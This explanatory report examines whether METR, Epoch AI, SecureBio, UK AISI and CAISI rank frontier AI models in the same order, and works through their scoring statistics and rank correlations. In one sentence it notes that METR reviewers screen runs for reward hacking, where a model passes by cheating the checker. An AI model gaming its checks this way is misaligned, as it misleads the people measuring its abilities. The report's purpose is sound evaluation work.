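# Do independent measurements rank frontier AI models in the same order?

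## How the main series score AI models

Companies that build AI models publish test scores with each release, and several outside organizations run their own tests. METR, an American nonprofit, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from dozens of tests into one number per model. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests models on biology relevant to the risk of engineered pandemics. Government institutes also test models, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When one organization scores many models over time with the same method, the results form a *capability series*, which shows both a ranking of models and a trend. Two series may rank models in the same order but differ in how large the gaps are or how fast the best models improve. Agreement between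 series is stronger evidence when they do not share tests, data or methods.

Independent measurements rank frontier models in different orders. In 2026 SecureBio compared an unreleased model with those it had already scored. On two of its non-public biology tests, only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, beat the unreleased model. On METR's software tasks, however, Opus 4 had long since fallen behind its successors. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 held the longest time horizon METR had measured, at about five hours, and that Opus 4.6 soon reached about twelve.

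Opus 4 may have been unusually good at biology. But it and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on those two tests, and SecureBio's comparison uses their scores on only the questions they answered. If the refused questions were harder, Opus 4's high rank comes partly from the scoring. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how each organization gets from a model's answers to a published score.

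### METR: task length as the unit

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon because a benchmark percentage is hard to relate to real work. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in March 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon reflects how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model runs, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

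In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a version of its task suite with 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are very short software actions, 157 come from the HCAST collection, and five are long machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. A program can check the result of each task. Only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, which matters because the best models now work on tasks of that length.

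METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to do it and timing them. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years' experience on average and get much the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. Where nobody succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the length. In a March 2026 note on its modelling, METR calculated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Because the professionals have no prior context for the tasks, a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project.

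To attempt these tasks, a model needs a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools and runs it step by step. METR chooses the scaffold and adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model several times independently on every task in the main suite. The results page describes six runs per task, while the March note gives eight as typical. Each run ends in a pass or a fail. Staff also look for reward hacking, METR's term for when a model passes by cheating the checker. Automatic searches flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them, so the scores depend partly on human judgement even before any statistical analysis.

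The statistics turn a few hundred pass rates into one length of time. For each model METR fits a curve for the probability *p* of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is zero. This happens when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets the curve's steepness. When β is high, the model succeeds at nearly all tasks shorter than *h* and fails at nearly all longer ones, while a low β means it fails some short tasks and completes some long ones. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Because some tasks are near-variants of one another, METR groups them into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A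 family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a lone task, instead of 16 times.

The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. Success of 80% means odds of four to one, so β(log h − log t) must equal log 4, and solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon (*h*) of four hours and a steepness (β) of 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour. If β were 0.5, its 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes. A rival with *h* of two hours and β = 1 would trail that second model at 50% but lead it at 80%, where its horizon would be 30 minutes. All such reversals come from differences in β. In its March note, METR also fitted a version with one β for all models, which makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both must rank models in the same order. Of the curves compared, this one best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, which suggests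 that some of the published differences in β are noise.

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success is not 50% on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The choice of tasks therefore affects the measured horizon more than the number of times METR repeats each one.

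The curve's predicted success rate quickly approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, but real models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and the fit can accommodate those failures only by flattening the whole curve. METR's note demonstrates this with altered data for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model passes every task under 15 minutes. Although the change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the fitted curve was steeper, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

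A second assumption is that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relation from data for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty barely changes between two and 30 minutes and is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. Stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the order of the models on it, so this matters less for rankings than for comparisons of how far apart two models are.

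Since May 2026, METR's results page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 1.1 tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new suite adds tasks that take people far longer, and the best models can now finish work that would take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update. Timing people on longer tasks costs more, and the human times for the new suite are mostly estimates. METR has also added tasks that no program can check, such as designing an evaluation, and its staff grade these by hand. The logistic model does not include those grades.

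### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

Any task suite is a sample, so a model's horizon would have come out somewhat differently if METR had commissioned other tasks of the same kinds or run each one again. A 95% confidence interval is the range of scores compatible with the data, given the chance involved in picking tasks and running them.

METR computes its intervals with a *bootstrap*, a method that resamples the existing data as a stand-in for collecting new data. A computer draws task families at random from the 80 or so in the suite, putting each back after drawing it, until it has as many as the suite contains. Some families are therefore drawn more than once and others not at all. The computer draws tasks within each family, and attempts within each task, in the same way. It then fits the logistic curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. The interval is the middle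 95% of the horizons from many such rounds.

The computer draws whole families first because tasks in a family resemble each other. A model that can do one can often do the rest, so 20 related tasks carry much less information than 20 unrelated ones, and drawing by family widens the interval to reflect this. If the computer redrew only the attempts, the intervals would be misleadingly narrow, because repeating a task eight times reveals little about how the model would do on a different one. The intervals can be very wide because the suite has few long tasks. For Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

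This kind of bootstrap leaves out some sources of uncertainty. It can draw only existing tasks, and METR's 1.1 suite has none above 30 hours. It also treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including the uncertainty in those times widened the horizon intervals by 14%. The intervals also omit uncertainty about which curve to fit, although the March note reports that estimates from reasonable alternatives generally stay within them.

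Error bars from different organizations may also mean different things. AISI, for example, plots standard errors. A bar of one standard error either side of a score covers the true value only about two-thirds of the time, so it is much narrower than a 95% interval for the same data.

### Epoch's index: one scale from many tests

Hundreds of benchmarks exist, but no model has been tested on all of them, and the older ones no longer separate the best models, nearly all of which score close to 100%. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) still puts models on a single scale. It uses *item response theory*, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Two pupils who sat different exams can be compared if other pupils sat both, because the shared results show which exam was harder.

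In Epoch's version the benchmarks take the place of the questions. Epoch AI describes a logistic curve for each benchmark, with its own difficulty and its own slope, which one can write as

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A computer adjusts all the values of *C*, *D* and α at once until the expected scores lie as close as possible to the real ones. Nobody decides by hand that one benchmark is harder than another. A benchmark with a steep slope sorts models sharply within a narrow band and is useless outside it, while a shallow one covers a wider range.

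METR's formula has the same form as Epoch's, but its steepness varies by model rather than by benchmark. METR measures the difficulty of a task by timing people, so its scores are in hours. Epoch infers difficulty from the AI results alone, so its scores have no natural unit. One could double every *C* and *D*, halve every α, and add 100 to all the capabilities and difficulties without changing any expected score. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one ECI point one-twentieth of the distance between them. Other anchors would change the scores but not the order of the models.

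A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI. Some results come from Epoch's own runs and some from independent leaderboards, but others come from the models' developers, who may have picked flattering ones. Epoch acknowledges this and relies on the independent results, which are published whatever they show, to reduce the effect of this selection. Because Epoch fits all the scores together, new results for one model can slightly change the scores of others, even if nobody has retested them.

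Using a single number assumes that there is a single thing to measure. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field. It therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For these, it asks that a model score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field, because models with very different capabilities get almost the same score near the ends of the curve. The cyber index uses many benchmarks that the general one leaves out.

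ECI also rates models relative to each other, so a high score doesn't show that a model meets any fixed standard of usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried the top two models on the index and four others on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### SecureBio: biology against an expert baseline

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is scored much more simply. It has 322 questions on practical laboratory virology, many of them with an image, covering the sort of troubleshooting that people learn in the lab and seldom write down. Each question comes with a list of statements, and the test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones to get any credit. Five statements allow 32 possible selections, so guessing rarely succeeds. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

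The comparison with people makes this percentage meaningful. Virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on average on questions that SecureBio matched to their specialities. That figure is low because the material is difficult and the marking is strict. It provides a fixed reference for a model's performance, which neither METR's horizon nor Epoch's index has in quite this form. But it does not help rank two models that both score well above it, and frontier models have now passed the expert baselines.

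Besides the VCT, SecureBio has three private tests, according to its *2025 in Review*: the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and World Class Bio, which covers very rare expert knowledge. Like the VCT, these are static tests, in which the model only answers questions. Two newer ones test agents. ABC-Bench has a model use bioinformatics software and plan laboratory work, and ABLE tests how well a language model can work with specialised biological AI models. An agent's score depends on its tools and scaffold as well as on the model's knowledge.

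Even this one organisation's tests sometimes rank models differently. The unreleased model that lost to Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 on the pathogen and molecular biology tests came first on the VCT and beat every non-OpenAI model on World Class Bio. Refusals complicate these comparisons, since a model with strict safeguards declines many questions that a more permissive one attempts. Counting refusals as wrong answers measures what a user can get out of the model. Excluding them comes closer to measuring what the model knows, but then the models are scored on different questions.

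SecureBio now publishes all these results on a public dashboard, which shows over a dozen metrics for models from nine companies, all run with the same configuration. The dashboard also has a Bio Capabilities Index, which SecureBio computes with Epoch's method. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai points out that the dashboard includes tests that other groups developed. A model's place on the dashboard therefore depends partly on which tests are included, as with the ECI.

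### Government institutes

UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems when it published its first public summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. For cybersecurity, it follows METR in reporting the length of task that models complete half the time. The lengths are experts' estimates of how long the tasks take people, not measured times. On this measure, the best models went from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI also sorts its cyber tasks into four levels, from novice to work that usually requires more than ten years of experience, and reports the success rate at each.

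AISI's biology and chemistry tests use more than 280 open-ended questions each, and it reports scores relative to people with PhDs, who got 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. For longer assignments, such as writing a laboratory protocol, AI graders score the work on a ten-point scale, and AISI has confirmed in a laboratory that some of the protocols work. Unless it notes otherwise, AISI runs each task ten times per model.

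The report is of limited use for ranking models, though, and AISI writes that it does not aim to compare specific models or developers. Its charts show the best result so far at each date, which gives a rate of progress but no ranking of the models below the best. AISI's published trends can therefore be compared with METR's on the rate of progress, but hardly on how models rank.

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes comparisons of named models. In September 2025 it reported how three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, performed on 19 benchmarks. Such a report directly ranks the few models it covers on each benchmark, but it gives less information about the many models left out. CAISI chooses which models to test for policy reasons instead of testing each new release.

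| Who tests | On what | How many tasks | Unit of the score | Last updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity | 228 in suite 1.1; harder tasks since added | 50% or 80% time horizon, in minutes or hours | November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General capability, with indices for separate fields | Dozens of benchmarks; at least four per model | ECI points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150) | Continuously; includes models of late 2026 |
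| SecureBio, VCT | Practical virology | 322 questions | Percentage correct (experts: 22.1%) | Continuously, on the dashboard |
| SecureBio, dashboard | Biology, including agent tasks and safeguards | Over a dozen metrics | One score per test, plus a Bio Capabilities Index | Continuously |
| UK AISI | Cybersecurity, autonomy, chemistry and biology | Over 280 questions each in chemistry and biology, plus cyber and agent tasks | Success rate, 50% time horizon, or score relative to experts | Trends report covers models up to October 2025 |
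| CAISI | Named models side by side | 19 benchmarks in the DeepSeek comparison | Score on each benchmark | Separate reports; DeepSeek comparison September 2025 |

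## What a high rank correlation between two series shows

METR scores models in hours, Epoch in points and SecureBio in percentages, so it makes no sense to subtract one organization's score from another's, but their rankings are easier to compare. The usual measure is a *rank correlation*, which equals 1 when two series rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are exactly reversed. Unrelated orders give values near 0.

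Researchers use two versions. *Spearman's* coefficient, written ρ (rho), depends on how far each model moves between the two rankings. For *n* models with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's position in one series and its position in the other, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Because the differences are squared, one model that moves four places lowers ρ more than four models that move one place each.

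*Kendall's* coefficient, τ (tau), depends on pairs of models. For each pair, either both series put the same model ahead or they disagree, and

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is easier to interpret because the two series order a share (1 + τ)/2 of the model pairs the same way. A τ of 0.6 means that they agree on 80% of pairs. A *rank flip* is a pair of models that the two series put in opposite orders.

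Suppose two series both rank six models, which come from three generations of two rivals each:

| Model | Generation | Rank in series A | Rank in series B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Newest | 1 | 2 |
| Q | Newest | 2 | 1 |
| R | Middle | 3 | 4 |
| S | Middle | 4 | 3 |
| T | Oldest | 5 | 6 |
| U | Oldest | 6 | 5 |

Every model's rank differs by one place between A and B, so Σd² is 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. The two series order 12 of the 15 pairs of models the same way and three differently, so τ = 9/15 = 0.6. Both values are consistent with broad agreement, and both series rank every newer model ahead of every older one. But the three pairs they order differently are the three pairs of same-generation rivals, so anyone choosing between two current models would get opposite answers from A and B.

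Adding older models raises the coefficients further. With ten generations of two, and every pair of rivals still swapped, ρ is 0.98 and τ is 0.89. Larger generations allow more disagreement within each generation. If 12 models form three generations of four, and series B reverses the order inside each generation, ρ is still 0.79. If the order inside each generation were random, ρ would average about 0.90.

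### Correlations between benchmarks

Epoch AI computed Spearman correlations between the benchmarks in its collection, keeping only those for which every pair had at least five models in common. This left 15 benchmarks according to its note on method and 17 according to its summary. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The note on method swaps the last two figures, but the summary and the newsletter version, *benchmark scores are well correlated*, both give the higher figure for pairs in the same category.

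A model that does well at mathematics tends to do well at coding too, and Epoch cites this as a reason to put all models on one scale. The correlation between individual benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Part of this correlation arises because Epoch calculates the index from those same benchmarks.

When two series have only five models in common, unrelated rankings reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, and swapping two neighbouring models lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9. The median over about a hundred pairs of benchmarks is steadier than any single correlation, but the pairs share many of the same models, so any bias in choosing which models to test affects every pair.

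A larger dataset shows the same lack of separation between subjects. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. In a regression on subject and scoring format, sharing a format had about twice as much effect on the correlation between benchmarks as sharing a subject. Benchmarks that use a language model as judge also mostly clustered together. Some of the agreement between benchmarks may therefore come from how they are scored.

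The models in that study also ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable values in a network. The largest of these will outscore the smallest on almost any sensible test, which raises every correlation.

### How the span of release dates raises the figure

Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates also tend to correlate more with each other, because general capability follows release date. Its example is METR's time horizons, which in Epoch's data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will come out in the same order on nearly any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and benchmarks may well disagree over so short a period. Epoch adds in its newsletter that wide date ranges help explain some high correlations on tests where current models differ, such as METR's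 and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

Sorting models by release date, without testing any of them, can come close to reproducing a ranking based on benchmark scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (Louis Zhu, 2026) estimates models' capability from benchmark scores, and across 757 models these estimates have a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with release date.

Two series can correlate strongly just because both correlate with release date. If each correlates at 0.88 with release date and they have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be about 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77. This product rule is exact for ordinary linear correlations and approximate for ranks. The 0.77 is above Epoch's median of 0.73, though the two figures come from different sets of models.

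Real series do have more in common than the date. The capability estimate in *The Price of Intelligence* correlates at 0.93 with Epoch's index across 504 models, well above 0.77. Suppose that Epoch's index also correlates at 0.88 with release date. The *partial correlation*, which measures how far two series still agree once the date has explained what it can, would then be

(0.93 − 0.88²) / (1 − 0.88²) ≈ 0.69

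On that assumption, the series still clearly agree on which models are good for their release date, but the correlation is well below 0.93.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the trend over time by fitting a straight line to the scores of 19 models by release date on each of five benchmarks, then keeping only how far each model scored above or below it. The mean correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71. In a separate comparison by period, using four benchmarks, the mean correlation was 0.90 for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 for seven from the following half-year and 0.43 for four from September 2024 onwards. The last figure could easily be far off because it is based on only four models.

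The correlation can be high even over a short period, as the 0.90 shows. Those months included GPT-4 and much weaker open models such as Llama 2 70B Chat, and any test could tell them apart. Desai and colleagues found that their main results held separately for models from before and after October 2024, but each half still mixed tiny models with very large ones. The spread of ability among the models matters most, and a wider range of release dates matters because it usually increases that spread.

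A small calculation shows why. Suppose each series measures a model's true ability plus a *model-specific error*, one that moves that model's score but not its rival's. If the errors in the two series are independent and equally large, then

correlation = V / (V + E)

where *V* is the variance of true ability among the models and *E* the variance of the errors. Let *E* be 1. For models from several years, *V* might be 9, and the correlation is 0.9. For models from a single season *V* might be 1, and the correlation drops to 0.5. If ability and errors both follow bell curves, the two series agree on 86% of pairs in the first set and on 67% in the second, where tossing a coin would give 50%. Neither test has become any worse. The models have moved closer together while the errors have stayed the same size.

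### One factor or several

If date explains only part of the agreement, the rest might come from one general ability or from several that tend to rise together. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines this question using the leaderboard of the independent firm Artificial Analysis as of 6 July 2026. The firm tests every model itself with the same software, so differences between testers do not affect the scores. Zhu kept 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main results use the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.79. The example with three completely reversed generations gave the same value, so the average alone cannot exclude that kind of disagreement.

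Zhu used *factor analysis*, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus a remainder specific to that benchmark. The variation that the factors explain is the *common variance*. Zhu fitted three factors, and the first explained 74.5% of the common variance. A curve based on release date alone explained about half of the variation in that first factor (R² = 0.505).

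To remove the effect of date, Zhu fitted a straight-line trend to each benchmark and repeated the analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points, to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the uncertainty is much larger than the 0.1-point shortfall. When the analysis included only one configuration per model, which left 89 models, the fall was 24.1 points.

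Adjusting for release date removes real progress rather than error, because later models have newer data and better training methods. The remaining variation, which release date does not predict, is what matters to a buyer comparing two models released at about the same time.

Zhu tested in two ways whether four of the benchmarks, which imitate paid work such as banking tasks, measure anything that the other eight miss. The results seem to be opposite.

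*Parallel analysis* keeps only the dimensions of a dataset that account for more variation than they would in a table of random numbers of the same shape. The 12 benchmarks together contribute 12 units of variation. The first dimension accounted for 9.53 units, far above the random threshold of 1.79, and the second for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The analysis therefore kept only one dimension, both before and after the date adjustment. By this test, the work-like benchmarks do not form a separate group.

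Zhu also removed one work-like benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, for models not used to fit the prediction. A single index, the mean of the other scores, explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors reduced squared error by 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055, and the reduction was clearly above zero for three of the four work-like benchmarks individually. Three factors also predicted the eight academic and technical benchmarks better, by 0.048 on average. They did better than the single index with linear methods, which predicted best overall, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

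Both results can be right because the tests have different requirements. The structural test requires a second dimension to be larger than chance alone would produce among 96 configurations, so a small but real dimension fails. The predictive test requires only that the extra dimensions consistently reduce errors on new models, even if only slightly. Zhu's second dimension accounts for 0.91 of 12 units, or about 8% of the variation. It hardly matters when one model is far ahead on the first dimension, but it can decide which of two models ranks higher when they are level on the first.

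The single index explains most of the differences across the whole table but gives little help in ordering two models with similar scores. Its typical prediction error was 0.47 standard deviations of the benchmark being predicted. If errors are independent between models, two models with identical index scores will typically differ by about 0.67 standard deviations on that benchmark, and either could be ahead.

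Cybersecurity tests provide a more extreme case. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a single component explains 95% of the variation in a table of models and tasks. Yet two benchmarks that both test vulnerability scoring rank the same ten models with a Kendall correlation of only 0.29, and some models' ranks differ by up to five places. For identifying attackers, the correlation is 0.24. In both cases, the benchmarks order fewer than two-thirds of model pairs the same way, though some of the disagreement may come from differences in how they extract and score answers.

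The reason a single dimension is so dominant is an open question. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch found a weak second dimension on which Claude models score highest, and took it as slight evidence for the contingent world. If the contingent explanation is correct, the correlation over several years can stay high indefinitely while the order of current rivals depends on what each company chose to work on.

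### From a high correlation to a reliable ranking

People often move from "the correlation is high" to "the ranking is reliable" in one step. Written out in full, the argument has four:

1. Two series put the models that both have tested in nearly the same order.
2. Arbitrary or faulty series would hardly agree so well, so the shared order reflects real differences between the models.
3. An order that is right overall is also right about any two models in it.
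4. So when the series put one model ahead of its rival, that model is better.

The rank correlation between two leaderboards depends heavily on which models are compared. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared two leaderboards of the same six models, one based on experts' judgements and the other on ordinary crowdworkers'. The two groups named opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 comparisons on which each group was unanimous, yet the leaderboards ranked the models identically, with a Kendall correlation of 1.00. This perfect correlation came mostly from having few models with wide gaps between them. Changing the group of judges typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points, and two neighbours on the leaderboard were only 0.8 points apart, which gave them a 38% chance of swapping. Jha calculated that at least one model would change place in 28% of repetitions. With ten models spread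 evenly over the same range, that chance would be 86%, and with 20 a change would be almost certain.

It is sounder to infer from agreement that the models really differ. Two series that correlate at 0.8 or 0.9 over several years are almost certainly detecting progress. But a correlation that high may only establish differences between generations of models. The work of Desai and colleagues gives another reason for caution, because two tests with the same scoring format may share a fault as well as a subject.

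A high correlation across many models does not guarantee that two tests will put any given pair in the same order, and the inference fails most often for models released within a few months of each other. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) paired the scores of 34 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most of the scores came from the developers themselves. The linear correlation was fairly high, at 0.72. But a model that scores 80% on the coding test has a predicted science score of 87%, give or take 16 points, so its actual score could lie anywhere from 71% to the maximum. The five best models at coding were within 1.3 points of each other on that test but spread over 9.1 points on the science questions.

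Current models are often this close together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of capability of each other. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the top ten spanned less than five months of progress.

Two rankings can have a high rank correlation and still order some pairs of models differently, even when both come from the same benchmark. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), the top ten models on an 899-question test stay much the same when ranked on a random half of the questions. Over 1,000 random draws, the Kendall correlation with the full test averaged 0.89, and the leader stayed first in 94% of them. Among ten models, a correlation of 0.89 means that two or three of the 45 pairs switch order. The paper reports that the test cannot separate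 models less than about two points apart, and cautions against ranking the closely packed models in the middle.

A flip between two models does little harm when they really are near-equal, as the formula with *V* and *E* assumes, since it then hardly matters which one a buyer picks. But models can also tie on one test and differ by nine points on another, as Amin's five coding models show. You cannot tell from a single correlation coefficient whether chance or a real difference in strengths caused a flip. More testing helps with chance, but if the models' strengths really differ, the buyer has to decide which ability matters.

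To examine the rivals separately, a reader with both rankings can calculate Kendall's coefficient once for pairs of models released within, say, six months of each other and once for all other pairs. The overall coefficient is the average of the two, weighted by the number of pairs. In the six-model example, the coefficient is −1 for the three pairs of rivals and +1 for the other 12, which gives the overall 0.6 that looked like agreement. A useful check has to combine pairs from several periods, because two unrelated rankings of three rivals match perfectly one time in six, and two unrelated rankings of four rivals one time in 24.

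## Epoch's index as a predictor of METR's time horizons

A rank correlation ignores how far apart the models are. A regression is a stricter test, because it predicts the actual numbers in one series from the numbers in the other. Ho and colleagues ran one between Epoch's capability scale and METR's time horizons. They took the models for which METR had published a horizon, fitted a straight line to a random 60% of them, and checked the line on the other 40%. The result was

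ln(time horizon in minutes) = 3.69·C − 4.58

where *C* is a model's capability in the paper's own units, in which GPT-5 scores 2.65. They used the logarithm of the horizon because *C* rises by roughly equal steps each year while horizons multiply. One extra unit of *C* multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. Doubling it takes ln 2 / 3.69 ≈ 0.19 units. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year, so at that rate the horizon doubles about every four months. The paper gets four months in a footnote and writes "around 5 months" in its main text.

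The same conversion works on the public index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the index, so one doubling corresponds to about 4.5 points. By Epoch AI's similar rule of thumb, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the index and the horizon chart are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis. If so, a good fit between them cannot settle whether AI progress is "really" linear or exponential, but it can still show whether each series predicts where individual models fall on the other.

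On the held-out models, the line accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). Single benchmarks mostly did worse. Of the 38 in the paper, 18 shared at least five models with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get with so few. SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, had a negative R², so guessing the average horizon for every model would have worked better. That is odd, given that METR's tasks are mostly software. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, METR's results were not an input to the index at launch, so the fit was not circular in that way.

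### Three rivals in December 2025

In December 2025 Epoch used the index to predict horizons for the newest flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a news report by Mordi, the fit had an R² of 0.92, and the predictions were 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Mordi presents this as a win for Gemini 3 Pro and says observed results showed the same order. However, METR had not yet published a horizon for Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2, and it added both to its results page in early February 2026.

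| Model | Index score, December 2025 (interval) | Predicted 50% horizon | METR's 50% horizon as first published on suite 1.1 | Later index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4) | 4.9 hours | 3 h 57 min | 153 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0) | 3.5 hours | 6 h 34 min | 155 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 (146.6 to 152.6) | 2.6 hours | 5 h 20 min | 152 |

The December scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Gemini 3 Pro was first in the predictions, followed by GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. In METR's measurements, Gemini 3 Pro was last and GPT-5.2 was still ahead of Opus 4.5. Two of the three pairs are therefore in the opposite order, which gives a Kendall's τ of −1/3.

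The predicted values were off too. METR measured GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 at about twice Epoch's predictions, and Gemini 3 Pro about a fifth below its prediction. Epoch predicted 2.6 hours (156 minutes) for Opus 4.5. METR first published 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268, and then 320 minutes on the larger 1.1 suite, with an interval from 170 to 729. The prediction is inside the first interval and just below the second.

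Part of the prediction error for GPT-5.2 may come from METR's change of task suite. Only the older suite existed when Epoch made its predictions, and moving to 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% but Opus 4.5's by only 11%. If GPT-5.2 gained by the same proportion as GPT-5, its horizon on the old tasks would have been about four and a quarter hours. That is much closer to the prediction but below Opus 4.5's old figure, so even these two models, which kept their predicted order, might have switched places. The two organizations also ran GPT-5.2 at different reasoning settings, Epoch at "xhigh" and METR at "high". The lower setting probably reduced METR's figure, which was still higher than Epoch's prediction.

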